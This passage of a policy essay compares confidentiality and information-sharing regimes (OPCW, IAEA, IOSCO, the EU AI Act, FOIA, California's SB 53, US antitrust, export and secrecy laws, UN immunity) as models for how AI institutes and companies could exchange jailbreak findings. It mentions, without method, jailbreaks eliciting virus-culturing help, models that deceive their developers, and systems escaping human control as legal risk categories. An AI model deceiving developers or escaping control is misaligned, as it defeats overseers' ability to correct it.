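Nuclear reviewers mostly see what their hosts choose to show them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, have to see more, because a factory that makes ordinary industrial chemicals could also make ingredients for weapons. A visit may expose a company's production methods or a state's military secrets. Negotiators therefore wrote secrecy duties, investigations and penalties into the convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. OPCW member states added a detailed policy in May 1997 and revised it in November 2017 (OPCW, 2018).

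### Who decides what is secret

The state that supplies information decides whether it is confidential and how sensitive it is. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW, may also declare information confidential if a leak could harm the state concerned or the working of the treaty. If a state sends unmarked information that looks confidential, the Director-General sets a provisional sensitivity level and promptly asks the state to confirm or change it.

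| Level | Harm that a leak could do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| RESTRICTED | Some harm to the treaty, a state, a company or a person | General reports on inspections, routine confidential letters |
| PROTECTED | Substantial harm | Reports on a particular inspection, unpublished details of production processes |
| HIGHLY PROTECTED | Serious harm | Samples from a site, process diagrams, lists of customers |

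An OPCW classification level reflects only how much harm a leak could do, whereas a Traffic Light Protocol label specifies whom a recipient may inform. Separate OPCW rules govern who may see the information. For example, under the Chemical Weapons Convention every member state may see the others' declarations about their chemicals and factories. If a state marks its declaration HIGHLY PROTECTED, the other members still receive it but must guard it more carefully.

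The OPCW also treats unmarked information more cautiously than the Traffic Light Protocol does. The organisation and its members must keep even unclassified information from the public until someone with authority clears it for release.

A supplier of information who controls the confidentiality mark may be tempted to overuse it. The policy forbids states from using confidentiality to hide a treaty violation or to withhold information the treaty requires them to share.

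### What inspectors may see and keep

Under managed access, the host of an inspection may point out equipment, documents or areas that are sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors must consider the host's proposals for protecting them, and must work in the least intrusive way that still lets them do their job. The host may refuse to show unrelated secrets, but it still has to demonstrate that it complies with the treaty, so refusing can leave it with more to prove.

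The inspectors may not record unrelated information they come across by accident, and their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The most sensitive papers, such as plans of the site, can stay locked up at the factory, where inspectors read them without taking copies. NASA protects pilots in a similar way by returning the strip of the report form that carries the pilot's name, so that it no longer holds a name it could leak.

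Information that does reach The Hague is available only to staff who need it for their work. Each job description specifies how much confidential information the post requires. Where possible, the OPCW stores files in a form that hides which factory they concern. It must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state's territory, which gives the state time to raise concerns.

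### Investigating and punishing a leak

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex also forbids them to disclose confidential information to unauthorised people after they leave, with no end date. A former inspector therefore still has a duty of secrecy after the agreement expires, though the organisation may find it harder to enforce.

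Any unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach, regardless of intent or consequences. Someone who ignores the handling rules and creates a clear risk of disclosure also violates their obligations, even if nothing leaks.

If a state alleges a breach, the Director-General has to investigate. He first checks whether the evidence, if true, would suggest a violation. If it would, he can suspend an accused employee, stop her salary or cut off her access to certain information while he investigates further. He may interview staff, consult the companies concerned and ask a state how it has handled the information, but he may not use coercion. If he has not finished within three months, he should send a progress report to the states involved. If he finds no breach, his report should include a statement clearing the accused.

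Serving staff who break the rules face disciplinary measures. Former staff may receive a written censure, be banned from working for the OPCW again, or lose financial entitlements such as those from its provident fund. In serious cases the Director-General may also waive immunity, which usually protects international officials from national courts for their official work, but only if he has established who was responsible and the breach has caused damage. A national authority then has to act. If the offender lives in a state outside the treaty, the Director-General can seek the members' authority to encourage that state to act, but he cannot compel it.

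The annex also provides that the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its own staff. If an inspector sold a company's production method to a competitor, the inspector might be taken to court and lose his savings, but the company could not recover its losses from the organisation. The clause probably made the treaty easier for governments to accept, since they would otherwise have had to pay for such claims through their contributions. It also leaves companies with most of the financial risk of leaks they could not prevent.

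A separate Confidentiality Commission considers disputes over breaches involving both a state and the organisation, and states can also bring it their disputes with one another. Governments nominate its 20 members, four from each of five world regions, but the members serve in a personal capacity. The commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with recommendations, which are not binding unless the dispute is between two states that have agreed to accept a binding decision. A state that rejects the Director-General's findings can ask for the commission to meet, which matters because he otherwise investigates his own staff. A company has no such right and has to persuade its government to act.

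The rules are weakest when a government is responsible for the leak. The government has to help the investigation, explain how it protected the information and take legal action against the culprits. The Director-General may also take the matter to the Executive Council, a smaller group of member states. But the policy doesn't fine the state or automatically end its access to other states' information. It is clearer about the savings an inspector could lose for a leak than about the consequences for a ministry that passes the same file to its country's chemical industry.

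### Iran's complaints to the nuclear agency

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, work under similar duties. Many of the rules appear in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), which reproduces a letter from Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharib Abadi. The Agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If Iran considers a facility's design particularly sensitive, inspectors can examine the documents in Iran without taking them away. The Agency may not declassify a document without the consent of the state that requested its classification, which is a form of originator control. Staff must keep secrets indefinitely after they leave.

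Reports to the Agency's Board of Governors, a group of member states, are harder to protect. The safeguards agreement with Iran lets the Agency give the Board specific information only as far as the Agency needs to in order to carry out its duties. The Agency may publish summaries if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree.

Iran complained in September 2005 that Western media regularly published confidential reports before the Board met. *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020), by the Iranian state media outlet Press TV, reports that Iran complained again in December 2020, after Reuters obtained a report on its plan to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Two months later, Gharib Abadi wrote in his letter that more than 1,000 people could open such reports on a website for member states, including some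 who no longer worked at their countries' missions. He also objected that the reports gave quantities of nuclear material in grams when the agreement allowed only summaries, and accused former officials of breaking confidentiality.

If each of 1,000 readers had only a 0.1% chance of passing on a report, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. With that many readers, the Agency's reports could reach the press even if its staff followed every rule. Gharib Abadi himself attributed the early releases to the website or to member states with access to it. The Agency can discipline its employees, but not member states' diplomats.

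The Agency published the letter at Iran's request and added no comment, so the document gives only Iran's case, parts of which are open to doubt. Without detailed figures, the Board could hardly judge whether Iran was expanding its enrichment, and the agreement allows the Board to be given specific information where it needs it. Iran also had an interest in limiting what other governments learned about its programme. Iran's proposals included less detailed reports and a right to veto their publication.

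The letter still shows how a suspected leak can damage cooperation. Gharib Abadi called the leaks a "critical challenge" to Iran's work with the Agency and argued that future cooperation depended on the Agency's ability to protect information. He named no inspection that Iran had refused because of a leak, so the harm he documented was distrust and a demand to share less. Iran was still complaining in October 2021, when a spokesman described the release of the country's secret information as part of a psychological war, according to the state news agency IRNA (2021).

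Iran asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to consider a confidentiality commission like the OPCW's. It might establish whether a leak came from the IAEA's staff, though it could not stop a diplomat from talking to a journalist. Without an independent finding, the IAEA has difficulty proving that its staff were not responsible, and a state that wants to share less can repeat the accusation for years.

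### How securities regulators exchange secrets

Securities regulators police share trading, and their national laws often bind them to secrecy. But a fraudster can trade in one country through a broker in another, so regulators need a legal gateway, a provision that lets an authority share secret information with a named counterpart. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), their worldwide association, set common terms for this in its *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002, revised 2012).

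The memorandum creates no legal obligations. The enforceable duties come from national statutes, which other members check before a regulator can sign. These statutes must allow the regulator to obtain records such as bank and brokerage accounts, share them with foreign regulators and keep what it receives confidential. A regulator whose laws fall short can commit to seeking the missing powers and apply again once it has them.

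Suppose a regulator suspects that someone bought a company's shares after secretly learning of a takeover, using a broker abroad. Its request to the foreign regulator has to include:

- the facts behind the investigation and the purpose of the request
- the information it wants and why that would help
- anything it knows about who holds the information
- the laws that the suspect may have broken
- any special precautions that the foreign regulator should take

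The foreign regulator may refuse to help if doing so would break its own law or be against the public interest, or if it is already prosecuting the same people over the same facts. It must give reasons for refusing, and it may not refuse merely because the conduct would be legal in its own country.

The regulator that receives the records may use them for the purpose it stated and for closely related ones, including a public enforcement case or a criminal prosecution. Any other use needs the sender's consent. If a court or another body with legal power demands the records, the regulator must warn the sender before complying and raise any available legal objections. The sender can object but cannot block the disclosure. The regulator may also pass information to an industry body that helps supervise trading, after making sure the body will keep it secret and not use it for competitive advantage.

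If a signatory becomes unwilling or unable to follow the terms, the others can give it time to comply, review it, announce its failure publicly, suspend it or exclude it. A committee of three IOSCO chairmen decides whether to exclude a signatory, which may put its case first. An excluded regulator must still keep the information it has already received confidential. Exclusion is a serious penalty for an authority that needs foreign records to win cases, so a memorandum without legal force can influence a public body more than the OPCW's rules influence a government that leaks.

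The gateway in IOSCO's memorandum protects the regulators who exchange records, but not the people the records describe. Regulators can send a suspect's account details abroad so that he can be punished, and the memorandum gives him no right to block the request. AI companies would want protection from such use of their own records. If institutes copied IOSCO's admission test and power of exclusion, they would need a much narrower list of permitted uses, such as testing models and repairing safeguards, to persuade companies to trust them.

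### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. The Act's explanatory text (European Commission, *Recital 167*) includes trade secrets, national security and the integrity of legal proceedings among the interests they must protect. Article 78 took effect with the rules on general-purpose AI models, before the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, according to *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from KAN, a German workplace safety body.

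Article 78 also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the Union if they have already concluded confidentiality arrangements that guarantee adequate protection. An official in Brussels who learns of an urgent flaw therefore cannot rely on a foreign colleague's personal promise of discretion. The UK AI Security Institute is not a regulator, so lawyers might have to decide whether the provision covers it.

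A July 2026 law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, investigative powers and lets it use what it collects under them only for the purposes of the AI Act. The powers cover most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those in very large online platforms. The Office may enter a company's premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and order access to the systems.

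The AI Act's restriction on how officials use disclosed information is much weaker than aviation's. The FAA may not use a pilot's report against her, but enforcement is one of the AI Act's purposes, so the AI Office can fine a company based on what it discloses. The rule should at least stop officials from using the same documents in an unrelated tax or customs case, but it gives a company little reason to volunteer an embarrassing test result.

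A commentary in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the Act protects companies too much. Regulators may demand trade secrets only when this is "strictly necessary", which the Act does not define, and a company can often delay them just by claiming confidentiality. The regulators may then have to go to court to see the material. The 2026 law weakens this objection for the systems it covers, because the AI Office can now order access and fine companies that answer a formal demand with incomplete information. The OPCW's approach is stricter in principle, since a state that withholds a secret must still demonstrate its compliance.

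### The jailbreak under enforceable rules

A treaty modelled on the OPCW's would partly solve the problem for the AI institute with the jailbreak. The institute's government could give the jailbreak method the highest level of protection. A central secretariat could file the report under a code that hid the developer's name, and an employee who revealed the name would risk her job and her savings.

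Managed access could help earlier, when the institute tests the model. Institute staff could read the company's results on the company's own computers and take away only a finding that a certain safeguard fails. The company would then lose less if someone broke into the institute's files.

Details of a jailbreak would still have to reach engineers at private companies, and rules like the OPCW's would slow that down. The OPCW may release confidential information about a state if that state consents. Otherwise, the Executive Council or the full conference of members must approve the release, and the recipient must need the information for its role under the treaty. If a jailbreak worked on models from several countries, governments might first have to settle whose information it was. Members of an AI treaty would need to agree in advance on a quick way to inform affected developers.

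A memorandum like IOSCO's would be more flexible, but it is mostly designed for cases where one regulator knows enough to ask another for help. A foreign institute cannot request a jailbreak that it has never heard of. IOSCO's signatories promise to make reasonable efforts to volunteer useful information, and recipients must keep it confidential, but the list of permitted uses covers only information supplied on request. Institutes would have to extend that list to unrequested warnings. Otherwise, a recipient could keep a jailbreak secret and still use it as it liked. The UK institute might also fail an admission test like IOSCO's, because it has no statutory basis.

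Neither model deals well with a government that receives a jailbreak and gives it to its own hackers. Investigators usually start with a sign that information has escaped, such as a newspaper article or a competitor's sudden knowledge. Hackers who use the jailbreak in secret may leave no such sign, and anyone who notices the attack may assume that the hackers found the weakness themselves. The OPCW's Director-General can ask a state how it handles information, but depends heavily on the state's answer.

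### Files are easier to protect than conversations

These protections took a long time to build. An expert group had drafted the OPCW's policy by June 1995, after negotiators had finished the treaty, but member states did not adopt the policy until May 1997. They changed it substantially in 2005 and 2017. IOSCO could work faster because many of its members already had statutes to rely on, but an amendment still needs a unanimous recommendation from the signatories. AI institutes would probably need protection sooner than a new treaty could provide it.

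Binding rules work best when everyone can tell exactly what is secret. IOSCO's memorandum lists the records that regulators may request, such as the price and time of a trade and the account holder's name. The OPCW can mark a diagram, count the copies and check who opened the file. AI institutes hold comparable material, including test results, jailbreak instructions and reports of specific incidents.

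The OPCW's definition of information is broad enough to cover anything that staff see or hear, but a discussion is much harder to mark as confidential than a document because nobody can classify a remark before the speaker has made it. If the remark later appears in print, an investigator has to work out whether it came from the meeting or the writer had the same idea independently. An academic who accepted a permanent duty of secrecy might hesitate to publish her own work on a similar subject years later, in case someone accused her of a breach.

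Penalties for any unauthorised disclosure, even an accidental one, also give participants a reason to repeat nothing at all. That is appropriate for jailbreak instructions, but not for a discussion of why safeguards keep failing, which officials attend so that they can tell their colleagues what they learned. At the same meeting, organisers could have recipients sign for the file of instructions and accept penalties for leaking it, then hold the discussion under the Chatham House Rule.

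## Laws that protect or override a promise of confidentiality

Guests who accept the Chatham House Rule or sign for a file make a promise to their host. The law may still entitle people who made no such promise to learn what was said, including judges, members of parliament and journalists who ask for official records.

A foreign criminal investigation can override a promise of confidentiality, as happened with Boston College's Belfast Project. Between 2001 and 2006, the project's researchers recorded former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised not to release a tape during the speaker's lifetime without the speaker's consent. The college's contract with the project's director limited this guarantee to what American law allowed, but the forms that the speakers signed left out the limit. In 2011 the British authorities, investigating a 1972 murder, asked for tapes under a treaty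 on legal assistance, and American prosecutors issued subpoenas. A federal appeals court rejected the researchers' objections, though it later cut the number of interviews the college had to hand over.

The same could happen to a forum on AI risks. Its host can at least state the legal limits on confidentiality in the invitation and keep few records. The host can also adopt the securities regulators' rule that anyone who receives a legal demand for shared information must warn the supplier before complying.

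### Freedom-of-information requests

When an official writes down what a scientist said in a closed meeting, the note usually becomes a government record that anyone can request. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both belong to government departments, so each is subject to its own country's freedom-of-information law.

The US Freedom of Information Act has nine exemptions, and three matter most here. One covers classified information. Under a 2009 executive order, officials presume that leaking information a foreign government gave in confidence would damage national security, so a warning from a foreign AI institute is fairly easy to protect. Another covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that a company need not prove that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. The information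 qualifies if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, though the court left open whether the assurance is essential. An official's written promise of confidentiality therefore has some legal value, but it cannot override the statute.

The third exemption protects officials' internal deliberations. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that it did not cover letters to a government department from Native American tribes who were pursuing their own interests. It probably would not cover letters from a company scientist lobbying for lighter rules either.

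These exemptions protect companies and governments better than they protect academics. If a professor tells American officials that their testing programme is useless, she reveals no trade secret and nothing a foreign government shared in confidence. Officials might withhold her name on privacy grounds but release the remark.

British law lets officials withhold trade secrets and information that another state or an international organisation supplied in confidence, but they must weigh the public interest in releasing it. They can refuse without that step if disclosure would be a breach of confidence for which someone could sue. The public interest still matters then, because courts consider it when deciding whether such a claim would succeed. A company that wants this protection should state in writing that it is sharing information in confidence.

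### Subpoenas from legislatures

Exemptions that let officials withhold information from a journalist may not let them withhold it from a legislature. The US Freedom of Information Act expressly gives officials no authority to withhold information from Congress. In the 1970s, Ashland Oil asked the courts to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee the company's confidential estimates of its gas reserves, and the courts refused. A member of Congress who reads such a document aloud in a hearing cannot be sued for it, because the Constitution protects legislators' speech.

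Congress is likely to use its subpoena powers on AI companies soon. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats and allied groups have signalled that their oversight will cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas his party will issue. Congress could subpoena an American company's notes of a confidential meeting in London, but it would struggle to compel the British host to comply.

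The Medicare emails, which became public at a senator's request, are a reminder of why legislatures have such powers.

### California's exemption for incident reports

California has tried to protect reports while still letting the rest of government see them. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using models internally.

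SB 53 exempts these documents, and certain reports from employees, from the state's public-records law. But the office and the state's Attorney General may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary. Because the law covers so few developers, readers may be able to guess which company an entry describes.

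The exemption is narrower than aviation's protections. It keeps a report from the press but does not stop the Attorney General from using it to seek a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. A report sent to federal officials becomes subject to federal disclosure law. Most of the incidents the act defines involve death, injury, or a model that deceives its developer. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody would usually fall outside the definition, so a company that voluntarily reported one to an official would have to rely on the ordinary trade secret exemption.

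### Why rivals fear antitrust law

US antitrust (competition) law can make a confidential exchange risky even if nothing leaks. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A company that loses an antitrust lawsuit generally pays three times the damage it caused.

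*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) groups the antitrust risks for AI companies into four categories: limiting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and sharing competitively sensitive information. The last could arise in almost any technical exchange, since a company that shares a failed safety test also reveals that its launch may be delayed.

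The hardest legal case is a coordinated pause, in which several developers agree to stop building a type of model when one of them finds a dangerous ability in it, and to resume only once they have safeguards. Felstead argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that this might be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as an agreement to restrict output. He finds the same problem in OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but assisting a rival would probably require an agreement.

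It is harder to establish how much exchange the fear prevents. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and Felstead suggests that they kept to publicly released models, possibly because unreleased ones would attract regulators. But they had other reasons to keep unreleased models from a competitor. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have also shared jailbreaks under existing law since 2025.

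### The cybersecurity law of 2015

Congress has already removed this fear in one field. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators", such as signs of an attack or the method behind it, and measures that defend against them. It combines several protections:

- Companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging these indicators and defences for cybersecurity purposes.
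- Nobody can sue a company for sharing them in the way the act prescribes.
- Indicators that companies give the federal government are exempt from freedom-of-information laws, and sharing them does not waive trade-secret protection.
- Federal and state authorities may not use them to regulate or penalise a company's lawful activities, though they may use them to inform new cybersecurity rules.

In return, companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The fourth protection is a use restriction like aviation's, and the others are legal shields.

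It is uncertain whether the act covers AI failures. Its definitions concern threats to information systems. Stealing a model's weights is an ordinary cyberattack, but a jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to culture a virus does not involve breaking into a system. Felstead sees some merit in arguing that AI research already qualifies, but thinks Congress should add an explicit exemption.

The act has also proved fragile. Congress set it to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026) and has lapsed once more since (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A funding bill in September 2026 moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing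 law*, 2026). The act still protects information that companies shared before a lapse, but a company's lawyers have to check that it is in force before they approve a new warning.

By late 2026, the House of Representatives had passed a version of the annual defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November to defend the extension, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. In early December, negotiators were discussing another funding bill that would last until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). If neither bill extends the act in time, it will lapse again.

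### What companies can use now, and what Felstead would change

American companies can already seek some protection for joint work on safety.

| Route | What the companies gain | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts apply the rule of reason, and damages are not tripled | Companies notify both antitrust agencies of the joint venture |
| Justice Department business review | A statement of whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan | Companies submit a specific proposal |
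| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | A defence against antitrust claims | The government starts the process, and the Attorney General approves the agreement |

Felstead would amend the act that provides the first route, because it expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. His amendment would allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a transparent process with a time limit and a review. It would apply only in response to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous ability.

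Felstead's other legislative option is an exemption for AI modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity act. Without new legislation, the two antitrust agencies could revive their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbour for AI safety research. He thinks the FTC might be willing, since its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, voted against the withdrawal. He also suggests that the Justice Department encourage business reviews, though he accepts that they are more onerous.

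Section 708 gives stronger protection but requires more openness. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that the Attorney General must find that the agreement serves national defence and that no less restrictive alternative would work. The government normally publishes the agreement and holds the meetings in public unless defence or confidentiality requires otherwise. President Trump has used the section for munitions and nuclear energy. Section 708 might suit a joint response to stolen models, but would be a slow way to warn competitors about a jailbreak.

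### The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced an exemption for AI, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, in July 2026. The bill borrows several definitions from the 2015 act. It would protect private companies that exchange information or assistance about serious AI security risks, including theft by a hostile state, help with biological or cyber weapons, and systems that escape human control. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development or release of a model.

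The bill creates an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued must prove on the balance of probabilities that it acted in good faith and that all but an insubstantial part of its conduct served a security purpose. A recipient loses the protection if it uses the information for other purposes or lacks internal controls to prevent that. Price fixing, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information stay illegal.

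Companies must also notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division before they begin a joint delay, but they need not wait for approval. The sponsors' summary, Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, describes notice as a condition of "any coordinated action", but the bill's text requires it only for delays and limits. Companies could therefore exchange jailbreaks without telling the government. The department could use a notice only to seek an injunction. Notices would be exempt from freedom-of-information law, so the public might never learn that the largest developers had agreed to hold back a product.

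The sponsors loosened the government's control as they redrafted the bill. In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed a version that would have required notice to the FTC as well, and would have let either agency remove the immunity by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Under the July bill, the Attorney General has to seek an injunction in court, which is available if the companies fail to prove their defence or if the department shows that their conduct would probably increase AI security risks overall.

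The 2015 act's antitrust exemption would do little for a forum with foreign governments. It covers "non-Federal entities", which the act defines to exclude foreign governments and organisations they control. It also doesn't change other countries' competition law, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for an anticompetitive agreement.

Schiff and Banks first tried to add the proposal to the annual defence bill, filing it as one of more than 100 amendments printed in the Congressional Record (2026) of 13 July. A vote to begin debate on the Senate's defence bill failed the next day. They introduced the proposal as a separate bill on 23 July. The House version, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. House, 2026), went to the Judiciary Committee. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense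 bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year.

Negotiators from both chambers still had to agree the final text of the defence bill, and in early December they were expected to release it within days. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* lists three measures on chip exports that leaders had agreed to attach. The antitrust exemption is not among them, though the article is about chips. If the final defence bill omits the exemption, the separate bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

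### The case against an exemption

Ferguson said in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would use safety rules to keep out competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports his remark alongside those of three other current or former officials. Lina Khan, his predecessor, argued that existing law already deals with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, thought the existing framework could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any AI company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

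Their objection sharpened as the companies asked for more. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a narrow antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that smaller technology firms also feared it would strengthen the largest ones. By October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

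Gail Slater, who led the Antitrust Division in 2025, endorsed the Schiff and Banks bill in a release from Senator Jim Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). She accepted that sharing between rivals can threaten competition but thought the bill kept that danger small. In the same release, Google welcomed the chance to collaborate on standards and benchmarks. Some caution is warranted because that goes well beyond detecting Chinese espionage.

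Kanter's argument is strong for technical warnings. In 2014, a year before Congress passed the cybersecurity act, the two antitrust agencies stated that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. The Frontier Model Forum's members have managed to share similar information about AI. A new statement from the agencies would probably reassure cautious lawyers with little harm to competition.

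Guidance would not do much for a coordinated pause. Mondaq's article notes that the 2014 statement may not settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction on output or innovation. An exemption could also do the most harm here, since a pause among the leading companies might protect their market as well as the public. The bill treats the two together, and it would be easier to defend if, after a few months, companies had to publish their reasons for a delay.

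### Export controls and state secrets

American export rules apply to conversations as well as goods. A scientist exports technology if she describes it to a colleague in London or to a visiting Chinese citizen in Washington. Published information is exempt, even when people discuss it in private.

Unpublished information doesn't become exempt from export control by being discussed at a closed meeting. To count as published, it must be available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example through unlimited distribution at a conference that is "generally accessible to the interested public". An invitation-only meeting fails that test, and a handling label such as AMBER makes this clearer. A draft can qualify if a scientist sends it to a journal or to the organisers of an open conference intending it to become public, but not if she circulates it in a confidential forum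 without that intention. The safeguards that make people willing to share information can therefore bring it under export control.

Losing the exemption doesn't always mean she needs a licence. The rules cover technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something, so they don't cover an opinion that companies test too late. Much unpublished technology can also go to most countries without a licence. The larger danger is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply, often with any controlled item. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety a year earlier. An American who gave one of its researchers an unpublished technical method could need a licence, and wilful violations carry up to 20 years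 in prison.

The rules exempt some useful exchanges. Certain controls on hacking technology do not apply when someone reports a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it. Since 2022, Americans have also been able to release some low-level technology to listed organisations while developing technical standards meant for publication. A similar exemption for AI jailbreaks would let an institute warn a Chinese developer without first asking lawyers whether a jailbreak counts as technology. Until one exists, organisers can keep unpublished methods off the agenda, or publish what they safely can beforehand.

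Chinese participants face a vaguer risk. China's revised law on state secrets, which took effect in May 2024, also requires officials to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would have adverse effects if released. The criminal law punishes anyone who illegally gives state secrets or "intelligence" to foreigners, with sentences up to life in serious cases. The Supreme People's Court defines intelligence to include unpublished matters that concern national security and interests, so a document can count as intelligence even if it isn't marked secret.

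The case of Xue Feng, an American geologist born in China, illustrates the uncertainty. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison over the sale of a database on the Chinese oil industry to an American company. His supporters said that officials had classified the data only after the sale. A Chinese scientist who describes her laboratory's test results abroad might likewise learn later that they were secret. Chinese law lets organisations share secrets in foreign exchanges if they get approval first and sign a confidentiality agreement, but this procedure suits a prepared document much better than an answer to an unexpected question.

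### Immunity under the United Nations

The United Nations can offer protection that no private host can. The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the General Assembly adopted in 1946, makes the organisation's archives and documents inviolable wherever they are. Courts in member states that have joined the convention therefore cannot order the UN to hand over its notes of a meeting.

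The protection is weaker once a document has left the organisation's hands. In 2005 Robert Parton, who had investigated the UN's oil-for-food programme in Iraq for an independent inquiry, resigned and kept copies of the inquiry's papers. A House committee subpoenaed them and he complied. The UN then won a temporary court order barring him from giving papers to two other congressional panels. A government's copies of UN documents also remain subject to its own disclosure laws.

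The convention also protects experts on mission, who carry out tasks for the UN without being its employees. They have immunity from arrest and from "legal process of every kind" for what they say or write in the course of the mission. The immunity continues after the mission ends and, like other legal protections, still applies after a leak.

The International Court of Justice considered this protection in the case of Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who reported to the UN on the independence of judges. Companies sued him for defamation in Malaysia over his comments on litigation there, which a magazine published in a 1995 interview, and demanded tens of millions of ringgit. The UN Secretary-General said Cumaraswamy had spoken as part of his mission, but the Malaysian courts let the defamation case continue.

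In its opinion of April 1999, the World Court concluded that Cumaraswamy was immune. It held that the Secretary-General has the main responsibility for deciding whether an expert spoke in the course of a mission, and that national courts may set his finding aside only for the most compelling reasons. It also held that Malaysia should have told its courts about the finding, and that they should have decided the question of immunity at the start. An early decision matters for an expert with modest savings, because a lawsuit can ruin her even if she wins.

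Ten years earlier, the World Court had advised that the convention also protects experts against their own governments, after Romania stopped a UN expert, Dumitru Mazilu, from travelling to present his work. An AI researcher might need this protection more than protection from foreign governments, but it would be hard to enforce in some countries. States that join the convention normally accept the court's opinion as decisive in a dispute with the UN, but China entered a reservation to that clause.

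Immunity for experts on UN missions belongs to the UN, not to the experts. The Secretary-General has a duty to waive it if it would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. An expert who used a mission to sell a company's secrets could therefore face trial. But experts have to trust the Secretary-General's judgement, and a powerful member state might press him to waive their immunity.

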